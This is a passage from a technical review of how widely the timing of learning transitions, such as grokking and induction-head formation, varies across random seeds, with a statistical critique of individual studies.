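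They also analyze a network whose only source of variation is its starting weights. The network multiplies k sums, each over a separate block of inputs that contains one relevant bit. If training follows the exact average gradient, only the k relevant weights change, each at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3 and three equal starting weights v, these equations give a training time of 1/v, so halving the weights doubles the time. A single small weight causes less delay. If two weights start at 1 and the third close to 0, the time is π/2, or 57% longer than with all three at 1, because the two large weights make the small one grow quickly. The theorems don't cover the half of starts in which the product of the relevant weights is negative.

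### Small batches and fixed datasets

The clustering by initialization may not hold for small batches. Averaging over 128 examples divides the variance of the noise in each step by 128. In the single-neuron model at its fastest learning rate, initialization accounted for only about 11% of the variance in T when each step used one example. The same calculation gives about 90% with 128 examples per step and the same learning rate.

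Barak and colleagues found additional variance in settings with batches smaller than 32, and more outliers at both very small and very large batch sizes. These observations are consistent with batch noise having a larger role in small batches, but they don't separate its effect from that of the initialization.

A fixed training set adds a different kind of randomness, because its sampling errors don't average out as training continues, as they do with fresh examples. The average gradient over m fixed examples differs from the true gradient by roughly 1/√m, however many passes the network makes. For n = 50 and k = 3, the advantage of the relevant weights is of order 1/50, which is also the size of the sampling error at m = 2,500. Constant factors could move this point considerably, but somewhere in that region the choice of training examples should be able to speed up, delay or prevent a transition.

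This matters for grokking, which requires a fixed training set. Barak and colleagues also trained on fixed sets of various sizes, and their networks grokked at intermediate sizes. But the runs that shared an initialization all used fresh examples, so their result doesn't show whether the initialization also dominates when the seed can change the training set.

### How far a tiny change can spread

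A very small difference can lead a run to a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some step, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They continued training both copies with identical batches and deterministic arithmetic, so any divergence had to come from that change. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, changing a single weight near the start led the copies to different solutions. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initialization scale still had an effect.

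Kwok and colleagues measure the difference between two networks mainly by the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one network's final weights to the other's and record how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends. If there is no barrier, both networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss. Barriers can also appear when two networks have learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, but the barriers remained.

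These experiments measure the distance between networks, not transition times. The copies reached similar performance, and two runs with very different weights can cross an accuracy threshold at the same step. The 0.5% figure also doesn't apply to plateaus. In the single-neuron model, the effect on T of a fixed-size push fades by a factor of *e* over a time of 1/λ. With 10,000 inputs, that is about a fifth of the mean transition time, so the sensitive period is far longer than 0.5%.

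Sensitivity also depended on the training setup. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network reduced it, though no tested combination eliminated it at initialization. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the Adam optimizer increased it. Many grokking experiments, including Ootani's, use both. Pretrained networks tolerated much larger changes than randomly initialized ones, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of BERT had the largest barriers.

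Summers and Dinneen had earlier found the same sensitivity in final performance. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), they made the smallest possible change to a starting weight, replacing it with the next larger or smaller number the computer can represent. On an image task and a language task, this produced about as much variability in final performance as any other source of randomness. They conclude that any source that changes the weights at all will produce at least this much variability.

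The contributions of the sources therefore aren't additive. If rounding alone produces the full spread in final accuracy, fixing the initialization or the data order barely reduces that spread. In a crossed grid, almost all of the variance would then fall in the remainder term *c*, as most of it did in Dodge and colleagues' BERT grid.

Sparse parity is different because a common initialization removes much of the spread in T. A tiny change can alter which of many similar solutions a network reaches, and therefore its final accuracy. But T depends on how quickly a weak signal grows, which rounding hardly affects in the simple models. Single-precision numbers have about seven digits, so rounding noise is roughly ten million times smaller than the batch noise in the same step. In the single-neuron model with 3,000 inputs, rounding would shift T by much less than one step. For rounding to matter,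 training would have to amplify it in some way that this model leaves out.

### Changing only the rounding

Ootani's grokking experiments suggest that such amplification happens. In them, a network learns to add two digits modulo 10, and changing the number of CPU threads could affect only rounding. Going from 1 thread to 4 changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. For one seed, the best test accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0, and for another it rose from 0.25 to 1. Runs with 4 and 16 threads gave bit-for-bit identical weights.

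The overall success rate barely changed, with 74 seeds grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Because both conditions use the same seeds, Ootani could use McNemar's test, a paired test based only on the seeds whose outcome differed between conditions. Of these 49 seeds, 28 changed to success and 21 to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 39% of the time.

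The 95% interval for the change in grokking rate from one thread to four is −2.2 to +6.9 percentage points, which limits how much the rates could differ but doesn't prove they are equal. Rounding therefore changed which seeds grokked much more than it changed how many did.

Ootani then compared a CPU with a GPU, using stronger weight decay and the same numerical precision on both. Of 100 seeds, 86 grokked on the CPU and 85 on the GPU. The outcome differed for 19 seeds, with 10 grokking only on the CPU and 9 only on the GPU. The interval for the difference in rates is wider here, at roughly 8 to 10 points on either side of zero. Ootani had earlier seen what looked like a large drop in grokking on the GPU, from 95% to 45%, and a similar one after changing the thread count, but neither appeared in the paired comparisons.

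In the thread experiment 16% of seeds changed outcome, and in the device experiment 19% did, but these percentages are not directly comparable because the success rate limits how many seeds can change. If the seed had no influence and every run were an independent draw at the observed success rates, about 115 of 300 seeds would change outcome in the thread experiment and about 25 of 100 in the device experiment. The actual counts are 43% and 77% of those numbers.

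Those two percentages estimate the share of the variance in success that comes from numerical noise, with the rest coming from the seed. The estimate from comparing devices is very uncertain because few runs failed. On the CPU, 14 seeds failed, and 5 of those also failed on the GPU, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Still, rounding appears to be a major source of variation in this network, alongside the data split and batch order, contrary to what the simple models of timing would have predicted.

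These results may not generalize, because both experiments come from one author and use one very small network on one arithmetic task. Ootani leaves open whether the effect would average out in larger networks. All the runs load the same pretrained weights, so the experiments can't show how the effect of rounding compares with that of initialization.

Ootani also measures whether each run groks within the training budget, not its transition time T. Some of the seeds whose outcome changed may only have made the transition too late to count, while others may have settled into a solution that never generalizes. Ootani does not report how much rounding shifted T for seeds that grokked in both conditions, which would show directly how much numerical noise contributes to the spread in T.

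### Which source matters most

The best evidence on what makes transition times vary comes from sparse parity, where initialization matters more than the choice of batches. Rounding probably matters much less than either, but this is an inference from the simple model, not a measurement. This ranking applies to fresh data and batches of about 128, and the evidence doesn't support using it for all cases. Data order should matter more with smaller batches, and with a small fixed dataset the choice of training examples could matter more than either initialization or data order.

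Rounding can matter about as much as the data split and batch order combined in determining whether a network groks at all, at least in Ootani's network. Ranking the sources of variation by their effect on final accuracy makes little sense, because any of them alone can produce nearly the full spread.

Few language-model pretraining experiments separate these sources of variation. Van der Wal and colleagues released three 160-million-parameter runs that vary only the data seed and three that vary only the initial weights, but they report no timing comparison between the two groups. Their timing results come from runs in which the seed changes both. They divided those runs into stages using statistics of the weights. At 160 million parameters, the last three stage changes came at about steps 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread across seeds of only 800 to 1,600 steps.

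Anyone can now measure transition times in the six separate runs, but each group has only three. If T is roughly normal, the standard deviation in one group would have to be more than six times that in the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The comparison could therefore show that one source dominates almost completely, but not that one matters two or three times as much as the other.

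## How widely grokking times vary across seeds

Most of the variation in published grokking times comes from differences in settings, such as the amount of training data. When only the seed changes, the standard deviation can be as small as a tenth of the mean. It is larger in at least one very small network and in set-ups where different runs take different routes to the solution, and probably also in settings close to those where grokking fails. Ootani calls the spread of transition times a "seed lottery", and plots with logarithmic time axes add to grokking's reputation for unpredictable timing.

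The early literature provides little information about how much grokking times vary across seeds. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, and in 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition after it has grokked. Ootani points out that mechanistic work of this kind examines a single trained network, and that researchers usually report grokking from individual runs. With one run per setting, researchers can't separate the effect of the setting on timing from the effect of the seed.

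### Five seeds per configuration

Kataria's main sweep also used only one seed for each combination of settings. To measure the effect of the seed, Kataria reran ten of the configurations with five seeds each and found a median CV of 8%. At that CV, if a configuration groks after 10,000 steps on average, the last of five runs would typically grok about 1,900 steps after the first.

The fastest configurations reveal little about the effect of the seed, because their spreads are about as small as the gap between evaluations, which appears to be 100 steps. Three slower configurations, with mean grokking times between 1,360 and 11,060 steps, have CVs between 8.4% and 13.6%. For comparison, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives a formula for the delay in which one constant varied by 16% across three seeds on modular multiplication.

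Kataria reports a maximum CV of 18%, for a configuration with little weight decay (0.1) and a low learning rate (0.001), close to the boundary where grokking fails. However, the paper's table of repeated runs does not include this configuration, and its largest CV is 68%, so 18% is not an upper limit. The 68% comes from the fast configuration in which one of five seeds never grokked. The other four grokked at a mean of 350 steps with a standard deviation of 238, and transitions at 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would produce these figures. The high CV therefore reflects a difference of only a few hundred steps.

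Kataria describes the repeated runs only as having different random initializations, so it is unclear whether each run also trained on a new random selection of examples. If the selection stayed the same, the 8% omits one source of variation. That would matter little when the network trains on 97% of all examples, because any two such selections share at least 94% of all examples. It could matter much more at 30%, where most of one selection is missing from the other.

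### A small share of a very large range

Kataria also attributes only 1–2% of the variance in log T to initialization. That percentage depends as much on the range of settings in the sweep as on how reproducible grokking times are. The delay between fitting and generalizing varied about a thousandfold across those settings, so even a large effect of the seed would be a small share of the total variance.

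Kataria's fitted law relates the grokking time T to width, data fraction, learning rate and weight decay. Applying its exponents to the settings in the sweep, and allowing for the variance the law leaves unexplained, gives an estimated standard deviation of about 1.6 for ln T. A typical configuration's grokking time therefore differs from the average by a factor of about five. A seed CV of 8% would contribute 0.08²/1.6², or about 0.25%, of the total variance in ln T.

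Within a single configuration, seeds account for all of the variance in grokking time. If a researcher had instead compared two settings whose mean times differ by a factor of two, the same seeds would account for about 5% of the variance. Someone who wants to know when a particular run will grok therefore needs the coefficient of variation (CV) across seeds rather than the share of variance that seeds account for.

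The estimate of 0.25% is well below Kataria's 1–2%, which would require a typical seed CV of roughly 16% to 23%. The configuration with a CV of 68% could explain the gap, because its variance alone, averaged over ten configurations, would be 1% to 3% of the total, depending on when its four successful runs grokked.

In Kataria's law, T is proportional to the data fraction raised to the power −2.04, so 4% more training data shortens T by about 8%, roughly one standard deviation across seeds. Going from the smallest data fraction in the sweep to the largest has a much larger effect, speeding up grokking by a factor of 11.

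Differences between configurations can also be mistaken for randomness in a survival model. Kataria fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model of waiting times, to all 356 runs after accounting for their settings. The shape parameter was 1.4, which corresponds to a CV of 72% and means that the probability of transition rises only mildly as a run continues. Kataria interprets this rise as networks speeding up once they begin the transition. But each configuration has only one seed, so the leftover variation includes any error in the formula for the settings. Repeated runs with a CV of 8% would give a shape parameter of about 16, and the probability of transition would rise steeply around the expected time.

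### A wider spread in a much smaller network

In Ootani's experiment with ten seeds, the latest transition came at about epoch 760 and the earliest at about 320, a ratio of 2.4. Ten seeds with a CV of 8% would typically have a ratio of about 1.3. The range of ten normally distributed values averages 3.1 standard deviations, so Ootani's range suggests a standard deviation of about 143 epochs and a CV of about 26%. With only ten seeds, the true CV could plausibly be from 18% to nearly 50%, but even 18% is more than twice Kataria's median.

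The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Kataria | Ootani |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers, 100,000 to 960,000 parameters | Transformer, 11,856 parameters |
| Width | 128 to 512 | 16 |
| Possible problems | 9,312 or 12,769 | 100 |
| Training examples | About 2,800 to 12,400 | 80 |
| Examples per step | All | 16 |
| What the seed changes | Initialization, possibly the data split | Data split and batch order |
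| CV of T | 8% (median) | About 26% (estimated from the range) |

The small training set is a likely cause of Ootani's wider spread. The initialization is not the cause, because all the runs start from the same pretrained weights. The training set contains 80% of the possible problems, which is well within Kataria's range, but it has far fewer examples. Random sampling errors in an average over 80 examples are around 11%, compared with 1% to 2% in Kataria's experiments. These errors persist through the whole run, so each split gives the network a somewhat different problem to learn.

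The small task also makes the measurement coarser. Only 20 sums remain for testing, so test accuracy moves in steps of five percentage points. A few difficult sums can delay when accuracy crosses a threshold, even if the network has learned most of the rule.

Ootani's network is also much narrower, with sixteen dimensions instead of several hundred. When many units could each start the transition, the timing depends less on chance differences in any one of them, as in the simple models of plateaus. A narrower network allows less of this averaging. The runs share the same starting weights, which removes one source of randomness, but each data split can still favor different units.

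Small batches may also contribute, since Barak and colleagues saw extra variance in their parity experiments with batches below 32. But they are not enough to make grokking strongly seed-dependent. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained one network on modular addition in batches of 64 and another on a physics task with the whole training set at every step. The physics task was more seed-dependent. In that task, a network of 6,798 parameters classifies 16 by 16 grids of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, as coming from an ordered or a disordered state.

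Manning-Coe and colleagues judge seed dependence by final accuracy and loss, not by timing, which limits the comparison. All their modular addition runs reached 100% accuracy, with final losses within 5% of each other. On the physics task, final losses could differ by more than 50%. That task has 300 training examples, compared with 8,938 for modular addition, and its network has about one twenty-fifth as many parameters. So the more seed-dependent task is the one with the smaller network and dataset, as in the comparison between Ootani and Kataria.

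Nobody has varied these factors one at a time and measured T. Training one of Kataria's networks in batches of 16 would test the effect of batching. Training Ootani's network with a larger modulus, and therefore more examples, would test the effect of dataset size.

### Close to the edge of grokking

Ootani's setting is also close to settings where grokking fails. The timing experiment used a weight decay of 0.1. In a larger test, 86 of 100 seeds grokked at that value, about a quarter grokked at 0.01, and none grokked at 1. By contrast, every seed grokked in most of the configurations that Kataria repeated.

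A simple calculation shows why timing should vary more near such an edge. Suppose that grokking requires some quantity x, such as the fraction of problems in the training set, to exceed a critical value x_c, and that the time grows without limit as x approaches it:

T = A / (x − x_c)

Suppose also that the seed shifts x_c slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If x is 0.10 above the average critical value, the CV of T is about 10%. If x is only 0.02 above it, the middle two thirds of seeds have times between 0.67 and 2 times the median, and about 2% of seeds never grok because their critical value is higher than x. The formula is only an illustration, but whenever T increases sharply near a threshold, small differences between seeds become large differences in timing, and some runs fail.

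The measurements are consistent with this picture but don't confirm it. Kataria's claim that the CV is larger near the boundary depends on one configuration that is missing from the paper's table. The configuration with a CV of 68% has the strongest weight decay in the sweep (3) and a learning rate of 0.01, which together shrink every weight by 3% per step. It may be close to the opposite boundary, where too much weight decay prevents learning, as it did in Ootani's network. But Kataria found that nearly all configurations with strong weight decay grok, so the one failed seed could have another cause.

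Ootani's results do show how far apart the critical values of different seeds can be. On a harder task with four input digits, 4 of 10 seeds grokked with 2,000 training examples and all 10 with 3,000. If the failures reflect a lack of data and not a lack of time, some seeds need at least several hundred more examples than others. Transition times probably vary widely between those two amounts of data, but Ootani reports only success rates for this task.

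Manning-Coe and colleagues reached the grokking regime in another way, by multiplying the starting weights by a constant. Larger multipliers favor memorization and delay generalization. On the physics task, variability between seeds increased slightly as they went deeper into this regime, and one seed persistently failed to grok. Their appendix reports ten seeds for this task and five for modular addition, but the main text reverses these numbers. If the same seed failed at several multipliers, the failure was probably not a chance event during training, since the multiplier changes the size of the starting weights but not their pattern.

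### When the delay itself is close to zero

Another boundary separates networks that grok from networks that generalize as soon as they fit the training data. Near this boundary, the delay between fitting and generalizing can vary widely relative to its mean, even when T varies little. Suppose a network fits its training data after 1,000 ± 80 steps and generalizes after 1,200 ± 96 steps, so both times have a CV of 8%. If the two vary independently, the delay is 200 ± 125 steps, a CV of 62%.

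Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, mapped this boundary for small transformers on modular division, with ten seeds for each combination of model size and modulus. They define the delay as the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, or zero if test accuracy reaches its threshold first. They count a model size as consistently grokking only if all ten seeds have a positive delay. For moduli of 197 and 199, no model size they tested met this condition.

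This criterion becomes stricter with more seeds. If 5% of runs generalize without a delay, all the runs in a set of ten will show a delay about 60% of the time, but all the runs in a set of a hundred will do so less than 1% of the time. A boundary drawn from the smallest of ten delays would therefore shift, and might disappear, if someone repeated the experiment with a hundred seeds. The criterion suits Song and Ye's purpose, which is to find where grokking becomes consistent, but it doesn't measure the typical spread of delays because one early run determines the result.

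When averaging grokking times, Song and Ye leave out runs that don't reach the required accuracy within the training budget, so their averages for slow settings are too low.

### Different paths to the same solution

In the results so far, grokking times seem to scatter randomly around a typical time. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* that runs can also divide into groups that pass through different stages of training. They trained networks with 40 seeds on each of several tasks, including a replication of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiment. In that replication, some runs reached 90% test accuracy thousands of epochs before others.

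To find the stages, Hu and colleagues used a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats a sequence of measurements as the output of a process that jumps between a few unobserved states. The probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and each state has its own typical measurements:

P(sₜ = k | sₜ₋₁ = j) = Aⱼₖ, and zₜ follows a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ when sₜ = k

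Here sₜ is the state at checkpoint *t*, and zₜ is a list of 14 simple statistics of the weights at that checkpoint, such as their mean, variance and overall size (the L2 norm). The list does not include accuracy or loss. Hu and colleagues first rescale each statistic within each run to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, since otherwise the statistics with the largest values would dominate.

Hu and colleagues then fit the model to the sequences from many seeds at once, using the Baum–Welch algorithm. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state and adjusting the transition probabilities, means and covariances to match those estimates. They repeat the fit with different numbers of states and choose the number with the best score on the 20% of runs they held out. The score penalizes extra states, and for modular addition the best number was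 six.

The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, so each run is a path through a small map of states. In the modular addition map, all runs start in state 1, where the network memorizes the training data, and reach a low loss in state 3. Some go there directly, while others pass through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. Of three runs that Hu and colleagues follow in detail, the one with the longest path converged last and the one with the direct path converged first.

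The paths differ in how the size of the weights changes after memorization. On the direct path, the L2 norm of the weights falls by 1.68 standard deviations between the first state and the next. On the slower paths, it first falls by either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues call the drop in the fast runs "just-right".

A linear regression predicts each run's convergence time from the share of checkpoints the run spends in each state. A state is a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. In modular addition, states 2 and 5 are detours. The regression fits well only on tasks where the map has forks.

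| Task | Change to the training set-up | Forks in the map | R² for convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | None | Yes | 0.977 |
| Modular addition | Layer normalization added, smaller batches | No | 0.514 |
| Sparse parity, 3 of 40 bits | None | Yes | 0.961 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | None | No | 0.094 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | Batch normalization and residual connections removed | Yes | 0.905 |
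| Handwritten digits | None | No | 0.049 |

An R² of 0.977 means that the shares account for almost all the variance in convergence time, but part of this fit may be automatic. If all runs have the same length L, and each enters the final state exactly when it converges and stays there, the share of time in the final state is 1 − T/L, where T is the convergence time. This share alone then predicts T perfectly, whatever caused the delay. Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting convergence from earlier steps. The result shows that slow runs spend their extra time in recognizable states, but not that those states slow them down.

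Hu and colleagues' changes to the training set-up are better evidence that the forks and the timing have a common cause. For modular addition, they added layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The network converged about 30 times faster, and all runs followed the same path. They conclude that the sensitivity to the seed disappeared, but they don't report the CV. If every transition comes 30 times sooner, the differences in steps shrink 30-fold even if the CV stays the same.

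They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, without batch normalization and residual connections, which help signals pass through a deep network. ResNet18 normally learns to classify photographs at nearly the same rate with every seed, but without these components some runs stagnated for a long time before improving. The 29 runs on the fast path converged after 3,530 ± 460 steps, and the 12 on the slow path after 7,260 ± 3,010. There were only 40 runs, so one must have taken both paths. If the ± values are standard deviations, the coefficient of variation is 13% on the fast path, 41% on the slow path and roughly 50% for all runs together. About half of the total variance comes from the difference between the two paths.

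An experiment with only a few seeds can easily miss such a division. If 30% of runs take the slow path, a group of five will include no slow runs about 17% of the time, and the spread will then look small. In Hu and colleagues' grokking experiments, only a small number of runs converged faster than the rest. If 10% of runs were fast, a group of five would include no fast runs 59% of the time. Some of Kataria's small CVs could therefore come from groups in which all five runs took the same path.

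The modular addition result also means that timing can vary widely, at least in absolute terms, in networks and datasets that are not tiny. Hu and colleagues used a modulus of 113 and trained on 30% of all sums, which are also among Kataria's settings. Each full batch contained more than half of the training set. Their network was a transformer without layer normalization rather than a simpler network with two hidden layers. They report a different mean convergence time for each path out of the first state and show the times of all runs in histograms, but they give no overall CV to compare with Kataria's 8%.

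### Losing generalization again

A network that has grokked may later lose test accuracy. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps. Test accuracy was high at around one million steps and later fell substantially, while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They call this later phase anti-grokking and also observed it in modular addition and in a small language model.

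Prakash and Martin report that the onset of this decline varies modestly across seeds and that the order of the phases stays the same, but they give neither the onset steps nor the number of seeds. For modular addition they list a test accuracy of 0.68 ± 0.11 in the anti-grokking phase, where the ± describes variation between checkpoints rather than between seeds. A single run of ten million steps took about 11 hours on their hardware, so measuring the spread properly with thirty seeds would take about two weeks on the same machine.

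## Induction heads and other abilities in language-model pretraining

Induction heads are known to form early in training, within a narrow window, in language models of very different sizes. However, most of the evidence for this compares sizes, with one run per size, so it can't show how much the timing varies between seeds. The few comparisons of seeds suggest that the timing has a CV of roughly 10%, similar to that of grokking in Kataria's configurations. Other abilities appear at much less predictable times, and small models trained with some seeds never acquire them.

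### One run per size

Olsson and colleagues based their window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens on models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They saved checkpoints of these models only when the number of steps had doubled. One checkpoint falls at 2.15 billion tokens, and the next falls at 4.3 billion if the number of tokens per step stays the same. If one model formed induction heads at 2.2 billion tokens and another at 4.2 billion, the heads would therefore first appear at the same checkpoint in both.

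Olsson and colleagues saved checkpoints of their small models, which have one to six layers, about every 50 million tokens, so the timing can be compared more finely. The transition happened between 1 and 3 billion tokens. These models differ in architecture, so this range doesn't measure variation between seeds. Models that shared a dataset were also trained on the same examples in the same order, which removes another source of variation. When Olsson and colleagues trained small models on books alone, the transition developed in the same way, so it doesn't depend on the details of one dataset.

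Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all of them. They again had one run per size, and they looked at only eight checkpoints. Even the full set of Pythia checkpoints has none between steps 512 and 1,000, so differences of several hundred steps could be missed.

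The learning rate can also make transition times look more alike than they otherwise would. At the start of training it rises gradually from a very low value, a phase called warm-up. This lasts 1,430 steps in Pythia and 1.5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' small models, so induction heads form during warm-up or not long after it. Suppose that the learning rate rises linearly over W steps and that progress in each step is proportional to it. The progress made by step *t*, measured in steps at the full learning rate, is then

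A(t) = t² / (2W), for t ≤ W

The transition time therefore grows with the square root of the progress a run needs. A run that needs 10% more progress than another makes the transition only about 5% later. In this simple model, warm-up halves the relative spread in timing of any transition that falls within it. Olsson and colleagues checked that the transition doesn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate. The schedule is therefore unlikely to trigger the transition, but it could still reduce differences in timing.

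### Three seeds per configuration

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) ran a more direct test in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on 1 billion tokens, with many batch sizes and context sizes (the number of tokens in each training sequence). To detect induction heads, they showed the model a random sequence twice and measured, during the repeat, how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They then fitted three connected straight lines to this score over training and took the first bend as the time of emergence.

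They fitted a law to 35 models, including six Pythia models, that gives the number of training steps before induction heads emerge:

U ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the context size. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by 35%. For Pythia, the law gives about step 410. This could be consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's step 1,000, because the bend marks the start of the rise and the Pythia checkpoints are far apart at this stage.

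Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the time at which induction heads emerge does not depend on model size, but their result rules out only a strong effect, not a moderate one. When they included size in the fit, its exponent was almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model ten times larger could therefore form induction heads anywhere from 26% earlier to 33% later.

They then trained six of the configurations with two more seeds each. Their reported means match their law if the values are base-10 logarithms of the number of steps, so the table converts them to steps on that assumption. The last column shows the gap between the checkpoints on either side of the mean.

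| Batch × context size | Mean steps to emergence | Mean tokens | CV across 3 seeds | Checkpoint gap ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 14% | 48% |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 15% | 36% |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 7% | 19% |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 2% | 11% |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 5% | 79% |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 8% | 23% |

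The CVs range from 2% to 15%, but with only three seeds per configuration, differences this large can easily arise by chance. If all six configurations share the same true CV, pooling them gives an estimate of 9.5%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 16%. The settings affect the timing far more than the seed does. The mean number of steps differs by a factor of 25 between configurations and the mean number of tokens by a factor of 20, and configurations that take more steps generally take fewer tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore does not apply to language models in general.

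In every configuration, the measured spread is smaller than the gap between checkpoints. With 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, emergence occurs at about 127 million tokens, between checkpoints at 100 and 200 million. A CV of 5% corresponds to a standard deviation of less than 7 million tokens, so the estimate relies on fitted lines to place each run within the gap. The fit uses the whole curve, so it can distinguish runs that crossed within the same gap, but a steeper rise can look much like an earlier one. The estimate of 10% could be too high or too low. Denser checkpoints around the transition would resolve this and take little compute, since these runs are short.

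### The same ability from different heads

Models trained with different seeds can also implement the ability differently. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. They tracked its development mainly with the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. They then repeated the training with three more seeds.

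All four runs developed induction heads, but two runs had two and the other two had one. The number of previous-token heads, which copy information from the previous token, differed in the same way. The position of the induction heads within the second layer also varied between runs. In the original run, the coefficient for the whole model decreased during the stage in which previous-token heads develop. This stage was missing in some of the other runs.

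Wang and colleagues describe the runs as very similar overall but don't compare the steps at which induction heads formed. Their results do show that the spread in timing can depend on the measure used. In their original run, the two induction heads contributed to in-context learning at different times. A measure based on the best head gives the time when one of them becomes good enough, whereas a measure of the whole model's predictions may also depend on the other.

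### Ten seeds at five sizes

The largest comparison of seeds in language-model pretraining covers abilities more specific than induction in general. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. They attribute the differences between runs to the initialization. However, the seed also changes the data order in the ten-seed Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, so the experiment can't separate the effects of initialization and data order.

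Each test consists of a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues define T, the point of emergence, as the first training step at which the model's most likely next token is correct. A run counts as successful only if the final checkpoint gives the correct token. For successful runs, they find T by binary search. They test a checkpoint in the middle of training, continue in the earlier half if the model already succeeds there and in the later half if it doesn't, and repeat. This takes about eight evaluations instead of 154. The search is guaranteed to find the first success only if the model never loses the ability after gaining it, so they checked this assumption. If a model lost the ability and regained it, the search would still find a change from wrong to right, but possibly not the first one.

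They tested four abilities:

- copying, in which the prompt contains a string and then all but the last token of the same string
- in-context repetition, in which the model must complete a word that it has already seen, such as "attention" after "atten"
- pattern completion, in which the model must continue a numbered list
- indirect object identification, in which, for example, a text mentions Mary and John, says that John gave something away, and leaves the model to name Mary as the recipient

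Copying showed the variation between seeds most clearly, emerging at very different points in the 143,000 training steps. Some of the smaller models had not acquired it by the end, but all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. In-context repetition emerged early even in small models. Indirect object identification emerged least reliably, and Baherwani and colleagues report that most seeds often lack it even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters).

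On all four tasks, larger models acquired the ability earlier on average. The true effect of size is probably stronger than these averages show, because they leave out the small models that failed to acquire it.

Baherwani and colleagues' conclusion about size concerns average times and success rates, and they don't report whether the CV also falls. The higher success rates show only that more of the distribution of transition times lies within the training budget, which could result from a lower mean, a lower CV or both.

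Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. This spacing is too small to explain large differences in the timing of late transitions, but it could be too coarse to measure most of the variation in early ones, such as in-context repetition. The probability of the correct token also usually jumps between two neighboring checkpoints, so the jump takes less than 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, but its exact duration is unknown.

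### Patching attention patterns

To see what changes at the transition, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeds with the one just before it. An attention head produces a table of weights, S, which sets how much each position in the text draws on every earlier one. The head multiplies these weights by V, the information stored at those positions, to give its output, S·V.

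One head at a time, they replaced the attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with the weights S′ that the later checkpoint produces on the same prompt. The head's output becomes S′·V, with everything else unchanged. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct token and selected the 16 heads with the largest effect. They excluded heads whose attention to the first token had increased from every position, because many heads attend to the first token by default when no other token is relevant.

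Replacing the attention patterns of all the selected heads at once restored most of the later checkpoint's performance. The effect grew with the number of heads, so the ability doesn't depend on a single head. In the copying task, two of the selected heads had gone from almost uniform attention to clear patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. In indirect object identification, one head had shifted most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

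This is good evidence that the rest of the network was nearly ready and lacked the attention patterns. It explains less about timing, because the earlier checkpoint is at most 1,000 steps away from success, so the test shows only what was missing at the end of the plateau. A run with one seed that succeeds at step 20,000 and a run with another that succeeds at step 100,000 might both lack the same attention patterns just before the transition. It is still unclear why one run developed the patterns so much sooner.

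The selection of heads also favors a positive result. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 384 heads, and the test keeps those that raised the probability most on the same prompt used to measure their effect. Selecting heads on one prompt and measuring their effect on another would give a fairer estimate. For a typical pair of copying prompts, only 6 of the 16 selected heads were the same. This is 4.7 times the overlap expected by chance, but the ratio varied between seeds from 1.4 to 7.6.

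### One task, several transition times

Within a single run, the ability emerges at different times for different prompts of the same task. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the network learns the copying procedure at one time but learns when to apply it separately for different kinds of text. Their comparison of prompts included only seeds that had learned to copy on all of them. All ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter model solved the original prompt, but three failed on at least one other and were excluded.

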